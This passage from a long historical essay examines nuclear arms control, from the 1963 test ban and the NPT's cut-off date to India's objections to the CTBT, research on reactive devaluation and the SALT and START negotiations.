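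Zhou cited such an offer to his Kenyan visitors as proof that the treaty bound America's enemies more tightly than its friends. He exaggerated in saying the United States would let every NATO country have nuclear weapons, but he was right that an ally might receive data that China would have to get by testing.

De Gaulle turned the offer down. That October, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs sent its embassies the *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) to prepare them for a campaign against the tests France planned in the Pacific. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither has signed the treaty, though both have since kept to its main rule.

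### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date

The 1963 treaty applied the same rule to everyone, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, divided its members into two classes. Article IX defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met the test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspection of its nuclear materials. The five could keep their weapons but promised not to help others get them.

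Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty set its cut-off date in the past, no country could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by rushing to test. A date a few years ahead would have encouraged several governments to test before it. The drafters also made the date very hard to change, since an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

China met the cut-off with 26 months to spare. If it had accepted a complete test ban in 1963 and kept to it, it would have missed it. A government that studies this history could conclude that it should refuse an early ban to gain a privileged place under a later one.

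About 190 countries nonetheless joined the NPT. For most of them, the main rival was a neighbour without nuclear weapons. The neighbour's promise not to acquire them, checked by inspectors, was worth having even though Washington and Moscow kept theirs. Many members also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. India, which had neither advantage, never joined. The treaty's cut-off date fell between China's first test and India's, so joining would have required India to disarm while China, its main rival, stayed armed.

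### How far the treaty answered the charge of discrimination

Article IV of the NPT gives all members an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. This offered latecomers something in return for giving up the bomb, but the military inequality remained. The offer also shrank after India's 1974 nuclear explosion. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by tightening their rules on sales. The tighter rules also applied to NPT members, although India was not one.

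Article VI is the only one of these provisions that addresses the inequality itself. It requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, no number of warheads and no penalty. The world's stockpile kept growing for almost two decades, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has since been cut to about 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons. Ghose, in *Negotiating the CTBT*, quotes the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, who told the United Nations in 1995 that the balance of responsibilities behind the treaty "was never honoured."

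Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This answers the complaint that latecomers must stay without nuclear weapons forever, whatever their rivals do. Leaving is most useful to a country that has learned to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under Article IV, because it has already done much of the work needed to build a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The risk that other countries will do the same gives nuclear-armed states a reason to restrict the technology that Article IV promises.

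Article X also gave latecomers some bargaining power. It required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. At that conference, in May 1995, members without nuclear weapons could have insisted on short extensions and made each one conditional on progress in disarmament. They agreed to an indefinite extension instead. In exchange they received stronger reviews every five years, a resolution on the Middle East and a commitment to finish a complete test ban by 1996.

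China carried out a nuclear test four days after the conference's decision, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both could say that the test ban did not yet exist, but the latecomers had just given up the power to threaten a shorter extension.

India was not part of that bargain, and it entered the last year of the test ban talks convinced that the inequality had become permanent.

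### India's case against the Comprehensive Test Ban

The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India's ambassador to the United Nations, Prakash Shah, told reporters that India had been the first country to propose a test ban, in 1954 (United Nations, 1996). In December 1995 India voted for a resolution supporting completion of the treaty, but by June 1996 it had announced that it would not sign.

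India's main complaint was that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date. The United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996) records Indian envoys calling for the phased elimination of nuclear weapons "within a well-defined time-frame." In 1988, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had proposed abolishing them by 2010. The five nuclear powers repeatedly refused a timetable. Without one, the ban would stop other countries from testing while the five kept their weapons indefinitely.

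India also objected to the scope of the ban. The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion." Outlook India reported that India wanted to remove the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory work, computer simulation and subcritical tests, in which scientists study nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator, said the draft banned test explosions but was not a comprehensive ban on testing.

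This objection resembled Zhou's in 1963. Computer models of a warhead are more reliable when scientists can check them against real explosions. By 1996 the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each, while India had carried out one. A ban on explosions that still allowed computer modelling would therefore have left the five better able than India to maintain and adjust their weapons.

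The leading nuclear states did give something up. France had accepted wording that ruled out even very small explosions, including low-yield tests that Britain, Russia and the US military wanted to continue, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. The demand to ban computer simulation would have been almost impossible to verify, because no inspector could have told whether a government was running a warhead model on one of its computers.

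India's third objection was to how the treaty would take effect. Under the draft, 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors, including India, all had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. The clause appeared on 28 June, after India had said it would not sign. In August Ghose said that a small number of countries had apparently insisted on the change to impose obligations on India. According to a United Nations (1996) press release, she argued that no sovereign country should lose its right of voluntary consent to a treaty.

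The clause left India's legal rights intact, since a treaty does not bind a country that does not ratify it, and it gave India a veto over the whole agreement. But it also led other governments, most of which wanted the ban, to hold India responsible for delaying it, and it provided for conferences on how to speed up ratification. India had reason to expect pressure, but Ghose overstated the case when she called it a denial of consent.

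On 20 August India blocked the draft. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the US disarmament ambassador, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

### Whether objections follow position

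Ledogar explained India's conduct much as Sinha explained China's in 1964. If both were right, states object to a ban while they still need what it forbids and stop objecting once they have it. China's record fits this pattern well.

| Date | Chinese tests so far | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1963 | 0 | Rejects the partial ban and calls for an end to all tests |
| November 1964 | 1 | Rules out joining even a ban that covers underground tests |
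| March 1992 | 36 | Joins the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state |
| September 1996 | 45 | Signs the Comprehensive Test Ban |

On 29 July 1996 China announced its last nuclear test and declared a moratorium (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1996). Eight weeks later it signed the test ban, straight after the United States. The treaty contained no timetable for disarmament, although China repeated its call for all nuclear weapons to be destroyed one day. In 1963 Zhou had called the promise to proceed one step at a time duplicitous, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs endorses a "step-by-step approach" to nuclear disarmament in an April 2026 report on how China carries out the NPT.

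France also joined the NPT in 1992, and it signed the test ban after a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996. India's position also changed after it tested, and it treated its old conditions as less urgent. It exploded five devices in May 1998, declared a moratorium, and said that September that it did not want to delay the test ban's entry into force, even though the nuclear powers had still not agreed to a timetable for disarmament. India has never signed the treaty.

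A ban's unequal effects mattered most to latecomers that expected to face a nuclear rival alone. Japan and West Germany were also able to build a bomb, but both had American protection, and both joined the NPT and signed the test ban. Among the states that objected, China in 1963 was at odds with both superpowers, France doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris, and India faced a nuclear-armed China without a nuclear ally. When Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained India's 1998 tests to President Clinton, he pointed to the nuclear state on India's border that had attacked it in 1962.

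India's and China's appeals to principle were at least partly sincere. India called for an end to testing in 1954, when it had no bomb programme to protect, and asked for a disarmament timetable eight years before the test ban vote. China promised on the day of its first test never to use nuclear weapons first, and its 2026 report repeats that policy. It also accepted the test ban when it had conducted 45 tests to America's 1,030 and was still far behind. Giving up testing was a sacrifice, though an easier one because China already had a working hydrogen bomb.

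In 1963 India signed a partial test ban that set no date for disarmament and left the leading nuclear states free to test underground, which is hard to reconcile with its later principles. Fallout was a pressing concern then, and China had not yet tested. By 1996 India wanted to keep its nuclear option and had a nuclear rival next door, and it would no longer accept a ban without a timetable for disarmament. Principle probably shaped India's demands, while its security and unfinished weapons programme determined how firmly it pressed them.

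The objections from Kuznetsov, Zhou and Ghose were self-interested, since each spoke for a government that wanted to improve its own weapons. But each accurately described an advantage that the proposed ban would leave to other states.

### The treaties in 2026

The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. Their May 2026 review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over Iran. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. He argues that these meetings cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them.

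Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that older divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses also remain. Iran has long maintained that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium, while Washington has treated its enrichment as a route to a bomb. On disarmament, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

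Many countries without nuclear weapons have tried to remove the distinction between nuclear-weapon states and the rest. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, bans the weapons for every member and has no cut-off date. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under the clause that India resented, any one of these six states can keep the treaty from taking effect.

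## Whether an offer loses value because a rival makes it

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same terms, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed them. Among people told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent called it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The share was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

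Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. Compared with attributing the proposal to analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised the share of favourable or neutral answers by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered the share by 36, so distrust of the Soviet leader mattered more than loyalty to the American one.

Ross's group found a similar effect in a much milder dispute, in which a concession looked smaller to students when their university seemed ready to make it. The students, at Stanford, wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. Stanford could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African army or police, or it could set a deadline for selling everything. When students thought neither plan was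 imminent, 69 per cent considered the immediate sale the bigger concession. That rose to 85 per cent when they heard that Stanford was about to adopt the deadline, and fell to 40 per cent when they heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale.

### Israeli and Palestinian plans with the authors switched

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the effect on people in the middle of a violent conflict. In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought the Palestinians had written it than when they thought their own government had. Ross later said that the Israelis had liked a Palestinian plan labelled as Israeli better than an Israeli plan labelled as Palestinian.

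The second study included Israeli Arabs as well as Israeli Jews. Both groups thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it. The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was then dovish. Arabs saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Jewish hawks did too, even though the proposal came from their own government, but Jewish doves did not. A government that makes an offer to a rival can therefore meet the same suspicion from its opponents at home.

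The third study looked at how people interpret the terms. A promise to "reduce strategic forces", for example, could mean scrapping new missiles or retiring old ones that were due to go anyway. A reader who distrusts the author may assume the second meaning and judge the plan by it. If so, precise definitions would reduce the devaluation.

In a related experiment, reported in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, the offer always came from the participants' own side. Israeli Jews read a news report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected a concession offered by Israel. The reported reaction changed how people rated the concession, as the researchers had predicted. A rival's acceptance can turn people at home against their own side's offer, which is awkward for a proposer.

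### Why a discount can be sensible

None of these results proves that anyone made a mistake. An adversary proposes only what suits it, so its support for a plan is a clue to what the plan would do. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes, makes this point and credits it to Ross and to Maoz's team. People who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it. Cold War negotiators gave each other reason to do so. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that Washington sought to limit Soviet advantages while leaving its own high technology unconstrained.

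A small example shows how much a reader can rationally discount a rival's offer. Suppose an arms plan is tilted by 10 points towards one superpower, and an American reader thinks either direction equally likely. Both governments know the direction. Each would propose a plan tilted its own way with probability 0.6 and one tilted the other way with probability 0.2, while neutral analysts would propose either with equal probability. If Gorbachev proposes the plan, the chance that it favours the Soviet Union is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. The United States then loses 5 points on average from the tilt, compared with zero if neutral analysts propose the plan.

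Both countries would also benefit from lower spending and less danger. The table shows the plan's average value to the United States, which is the tilt plus this shared benefit.

| Author | Chance that the plan favours the Soviet Union | Value with a shared benefit of 8 | Value with a shared benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 25% | 13 | 9 |
| Neutral analysts | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Gorbachev | 75% | 3 | −1 |

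A perfectly rational reader would value a proposal less when a rival makes it, but whether to refuse it depends on how much both sides stand to gain. This reader would value the same text 10 points lower under Gorbachev's name than under Reagan's, but should still accept Gorbachev's plan when the shared benefit is 8 and refuse it only when the benefit is as low as 4.

People often overlook the shared gain. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) describes a "fixed-pie" bias among American negotiators, who tend to assume that a competitor's interests oppose theirs on most or all issues. Negotiators with this bias judged their counterparts' interests less accurately, asked less about them and overestimated how well they themselves understood the issues. In the example, such negotiators would set the shared benefit at zero and turn down every Soviet plan.

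Concern about relative gains can also lower the value of an offer, whoever makes it. Eddy Yeung and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment on trade during the trade war between China and the United States. According to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, people wanted their own country to gain more when both countries would gain, but concern for the foreign partner offset that preference when the partner would lose. Respondents did not treat every loss to a rival as a gain for themselves, though they were judging trade, which threatens people less directly than weapons do.

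### How an experiment could isolate bias

The Bay Area and Israeli studies changed only the name of the plan's author. That change affects both how people feel about the plan and what they have reason to believe about it. An experiment that aims to isolate bias has to remove or measure the second effect.

Researchers could tell respondents exactly what each side would gain. Once an American knows that a plan is worth 8 points to each country, knowing who proposed it adds no information about its value. Or they could tell respondents that a computer, not the adversary, had picked the plan at random from a list. A rational discount should disappear in both cases, so any discount that remained would be evidence of bias. The researchers would also have to assure respondents that both sides would comply, since people may suspect an adversary of proposing limits that it knows how to evade.

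Researchers could instead ask each respondent how likely the adversary would be to propose a fair plan, and how likely it would be to propose one that favours itself. They could then calculate how much the respondent's own beliefs justify discounting the offer. Someone whose answers imply a 75 per cent chance that the plan favours the adversary, but who puts the chance at 95 per cent, has discounted too much. This method cannot detect bias in the starting beliefs, which may account for most of the bias.

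In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and work out what a fully rational player would do. Yoder and Haynes did this with a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which a cooperative player can reassure a wary one by taking a risk first. Their participants cooperated less than the model predicted, and their cooperation depended heavily on how much trust they started with. This shortfall could still be rational, because a player who expects others to misunderstand the game has reason to be more cautious than the model assumes.

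Disagreement about the same evidence is also hard to interpret. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun used the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test how Americans respond to costly signals of reassurance. People who had needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signals left opinion more divided. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's beliefs.

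But opinions can move apart without bias. In the earlier example of a government that gives up tests it needed, both officials apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same announcement, yet the gap between their beliefs grows from 25 points to 45. An experiment shows motivated scepticism only if suspicious people change their minds less than their starting beliefs can explain.

### Suspicion in China and the United States

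Several recent experiments in the two countries measure how people perceive threats, which affects how they would judge an offer, but do not test that judgement directly. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024) and found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both publics. People saw their own country's actions as defensive and failed to realise how the other side saw them. This pattern was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents, according to an earlier summary of the results.

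The researchers also tested a popular remedy, asking people to look at the situation from the other country's point of view. This changed the policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. The researchers conclude that the exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who already believes a rival is hostile may imagine its hostile plans in more detail.

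*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses data from Chinese and American surveys and experiments, reports the opposite, that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on how threatened people feel beforehand. Abbe's review similarly concludes that perspective-taking can help negotiators but can worsen security dilemma thinking when they already see a serious threat. A meta-analysis she cites found that perspective-taking produced joint gains only when both sides saw their task as collaborative. She also finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be growing similarly negative.

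Other reassurances did little better. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Bell and Quek surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce fear: recognisably defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side's measures frighten the other. None of these prompts easily lowered the perceived threat. But a reminder in a survey is a weak treatment, and inspectors or dismantled weapons might affect people more.

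The stronger side can be suspicious too. Caleb Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling their nation is powerful makes people perceive more threat, because they rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs. Pomeroy draws on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and Cold War texts by American officials.

### From survey respondents to governments

A respondent reads a paragraph and answers within minutes, while a government can spend months on an offer, with lawyers to examine the wording and intelligence officers to estimate what the rival has. It can also ask the other side what a term means and propose a different one. This should reduce its uncertainty, and therefore the rational part of the discount.

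Whether it also reduces bias is less clear. For *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments in which people decided in groups. Groups were as susceptible as individuals to reactive devaluation and two other biases that make people more hawkish. Giving groups a hierarchy or more diverse members did not help much. In a 2025 study by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two others, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less after getting new information. If an advisory committee behaves similarly, a rival's costly signal may have less effect on it than on any one of its members.

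Officials may also resemble the public more than critics of these experiments suppose. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. When Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested members of Israel's parliament in 2018, costly signals affected the politicians' judgment of an adversary's resolve. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

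These studies of elites make it harder to dismiss the Bay Area result as limited to pedestrians. But they still concern individuals, and most test reactions to threats. Politicians may be readier to believe a signal that a state will fight than a signal that it will keep a promise to disarm.

Surveys also reveal little about the domestic interests that shape a government's answer, because respondents have no missile programme to protect and no generals to satisfy. Officials who worry about public opinion may also misread it. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared 4,852 American foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. So a government could reject an offer that both its officials and its voters would have accepted, because the officials misjudged the voters.

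### How Dulles explained Soviet conciliation

In the 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, handled evidence that the Soviet Union was becoming less hostile. Holsti collected 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements and scored more than 3,500 assertions in them about the Soviet Union. The scores measured how hostile Dulles considered Soviet policy, how strong and successful he thought the country was, and whether he thought it good or bad overall.

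In periods when Dulles saw less Soviet hostility, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, with correlations above 0.7. The correlation between his overall opinion of the country and its behaviour was close to zero. Holsti concluded that Dulles held an "inherent bad faith" view of the Soviet Union, taking hostile acts as evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted and friendly acts as evidence only that they were too weak to pursue it.

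When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the decision to a labour shortage. He said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. On this view, Moscow would have confirmed the threat whether it kept the soldiers or released them.

Dulles may have been right about the cause, since the Soviet economy did need workers and the nuclear balance in those years heavily favoured the United States. But he may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A state that is short of money and workers has a strong reason to want an arms agreement and to keep it, at least until it recovers. Dulles assumed that an offer made from weakness could not be sincere, which ruled out the possibility that the Soviet Union sincerely wanted limits because it was weak.

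Holsti worked from Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state makes such statements partly for effect. But Dulles was just as dismissive of the 1958 Soviet test halt in private. He argued for an American halt anyway, so his opinion of Soviet motives did not determine his policy.

### The disarmament exchange of May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted troop ceilings that Britain and France had proposed with American support. The ceilings would have limited the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million soldiers each, and Britain and France to 650,000. Moscow had long preferred that every great power cut its forces by a third, which would have kept the larger Soviet army ahead. It also accepted a compromise under which states would begin eliminating nuclear weapons once they had made three quarters of their conventional cuts.

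This was a large concession on paper. By Khrushchev's later figures, the Soviet Union had about 5.8 million men under arms, so it would have had to release at least 4.3 million. The United States, with about 2.9 million, would have released 1.4 million. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it looked too good to be true. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed the Soviet acceptance of Western ideas, and the talks then went into recess. In September the United States placed a reservation on all the positions it had taken before the Geneva summit, so it no longer stood by the plan.

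In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concludes from declassified American documents that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms, but that the US government did not want an agreement. On this account, the sequence was not reactive devaluation, although it looks like it because the plan lost its appeal as soon as the adversary agreed to it.

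Game theorists call this situation Deadlock. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual disarmament. Reassurance cannot help, because that side would refuse even if it were certain its rival would comply. Evangelista therefore doubts explanations based on individual leaders' misperceptions and puts more weight on domestic groups that favoured arming.

Dates can help distinguish the two explanations. If American officials had wanted the plan in April and turned against it after the Soviet offer of 10 May, that would suggest devaluation, unless they had learned something new about the terms. If they had never wanted it, Moscow's acceptance only forced them to say so. Evangelista concludes that they had never wanted it. His sources include policy papers from 1953, December 1954 and April 1955, and memoranda that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence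 secretary wrote in June 1955.

The Soviet proposal also gave Washington some legitimate reasons for caution. It called for states to close their foreign bases, which would have hurt the United States and its allies far more than the Soviet Union. The Soviets admitted that a government could hide nuclear material from inspectors, yet they still proposed eliminating nuclear weapons, in which the United States was well ahead. A careful American official could have rejected those terms no matter who proposed them.

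The Americans could have responded to those flaws by bargaining for a version that kept the ceilings on soldiers and dropped the clause on bases. Instead they withdrew from their own earlier positions. Distrust of Moscow may have made the withdrawal easier to defend, but Evangelista's evidence suggests they would have given a more trusted Soviet government the same answer.

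## What archives show about the proposers' motives

Private records from the 1970s and 1980s support much of what rivals suspected about restraint proposals. Officials in Washington and Moscow often did want an advantage. Many also wanted to make nuclear war less likely, and colleagues sometimes backed the same proposal for opposite reasons.

### The stability theory

Scholars long explained the superpower arms talks mainly as an attempt to make both sides safer. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article by the historian James Cameron, traces this view to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. The two men worried that the side that struck first in a nuclear war would gain an enormous advantage by destroying the other's weapons on the ground. In a crisis, each government might therefore attack only because it expected the other to.

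Schelling and Halperin thought arms control should favour weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. It should limit weapons accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles, along with defences that could stop retaliation weakened by such an attack. Both countries would remain vulnerable, so neither would gain by striking first.

Missiles with several independently aimed warheads, called MIRVs, undermine this arrangement. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and faces retaliation from the other 500. With five warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 400 and have 600 left. A limit on missiles alone makes this worse, because it holds down the number of targets while warheads keep increasing. An official who cared only about stability would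 therefore have wanted to limit MIRVs, whichever side was ahead.

### SALT and the missiles with several warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, and 740 submarine missiles to 656. It put no limit on MIRVs, which only the United States had deployed. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a letter from that June in which Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, explained to Ronald Reagan that the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against a Soviet total of 3,700.

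In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John D. Maurer argues that a central American purpose in the talks was to channel nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. In August 1971, Nixon had told his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves."

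A Soviet official who suspected Nixon of seeking an advantage would have been right about his intentions, but the agreement did not lock that advantage in. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

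Kissinger later defended the MIRV decision in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that President Johnson had made it and Nixon's administration had made it irrevocable. During the Vietnam War, MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme, and the Soviet missile force was growing rapidly. He also wrote that officials had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Kissinger was defending his own record, but fear of the Soviet build-up plausibly mattered as well as the wish for superiority.

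In May 1969, Kissinger sent Nixon a staff paper on arms limitation (Kissinger 1969, *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*). The staff hoped an agreement would give the US an edge, but they also wanted it to save money and make both sides less nervous. They doubted that the options under study would achieve any of these aims. American spending on strategic forces, for example, would fall only from $15.85 billion a year to about $14.7 billion.

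The staff also estimated how many people each country could kill in retaliation in 1978 if the other struck first. A ban on both MIRVs and missile defences would leave the American figure about the same but raise the Soviet one by more than 70 per cent, adding over 40 million American deaths. The best option for the United States let it keep 500 defensive missiles, its MIRVs and its bombers, but the staff found it hard to see how Moscow could accept that.

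According to the stability theory, the larger Soviet figure mattered little, because the United States did not plan to attack and its ability to retaliate would be unchanged. Kissinger reported this argument but questioned whether a president would be as resolute in a crisis if the Soviet Union could do more damage. He suspected that Moscow was keen on talks because an agreement would legitimize a Soviet build-up. He also noticed that analysts had assumed the worst the Soviets could do within an agreement's limits, but had used ordinary intelligence projections for a world without an agreement. This made every agreement look more favourable to Moscow than it might have been.

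Kissinger tentatively concluded that a ban on missile defences served Soviet interests much more than American ones. Yet in April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two bases, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted in principle.

The Pentagon had backed low limits because it expected no money for more bases, but its attitude changed when the money seemed within reach. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that in the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more bases if they defended missile fields in the Midwest. In 1971 the United States demanded four bases for every Soviet one, then fell back to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed placing interceptors beside every American missile silo while the Soviet Union kept only its base at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused to go that far, having concluded that Moscow would accept only equality.

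This episode is stronger evidence than the staff paper that Washington sought an advantage, because it asked for more after the Soviet Union had accepted equal terms. The final treaty was equal because Soviet negotiators insisted on equality.

Nixon also had a diplomatic reason to sign. In *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of his book on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, James Graham Wilson argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of détente, their effort to improve relations with Moscow, and that the deal's details did not matter to them. A few weeks before the treaty, Nixon told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. Nixon therefore probably did not design each limit carefully to favour the United States, though officials below him were trying to do so.

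### START and the language of stability

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) ran from 1982 to 1991 and produced the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces deeply. Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the language of stability to tilt the nuclear balance in America's favour. By American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles in 1980, while the United States had 24 per cent on land and half on submarines, which are much harder to find and destroy. Cuts to land-based missiles would therefore mainly reduce Soviet forces.

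When Reagan announced the talks in November 1981, he did not mention stability. By the following April the nuclear freeze movement was growing, and Haig, now secretary of state, told Reagan he needed a dramatic proposal to put him "on the side of the Angels." In May Reagan proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third and keeping no more than half of the rest on land. He said this would make deterrence more stable.

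The table compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the treaty they signed in 1991.

| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | Treaty and side agreements, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits, linked to cuts in offensive weapons | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Soviet force cut from 308 to 154 |
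| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Each side pledges to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear ones, without inspection |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Allowed, with many left uncounted |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

Officials on both sides understood that the cuts would hurt the Soviet Union more. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the American limits would require an expensive rebuilding of Soviet forces while leaving the structure of American forces unchanged. In October 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

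The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* from May 1988 shows similar candour about how to count cruise missiles on bombers. The United States wanted each of its bombers to count as carrying 10 missiles, although a B-52 could carry 20. General Welch of the air force said that Soviet bombers carried fewer, so Moscow could fairly ask that they count as carrying 8. He added, "Of course, we should not agree to that, but it may seem just." The final treaty counted Soviet bombers as carrying 8.

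At the same meeting, George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig, described Soviet proposals on sea-launched cruise missiles as an assault on the US Navy's capability. He had a point, since the Soviet Union wanted to restrict a weapon in which it was behind. But he also told the navy that its proposed allowance of 1,500 nuclear cruise missiles was about double what the navy was actually considering. Admiral Trost, the navy's chief, insisted that the navy needed all 1,500.

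A desire for stability explains some of the treaty well. The heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads and sat in a fixed silo, so it was both a threat and a tempting target. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry also wanted to rely on it less. A desire for advantage better explains why the treaty left the United States so free to deploy cruise missiles and more accurate submarine missiles. Those weapons could also destroy Soviet silos, so stability does not explain the freedom to deploy them.

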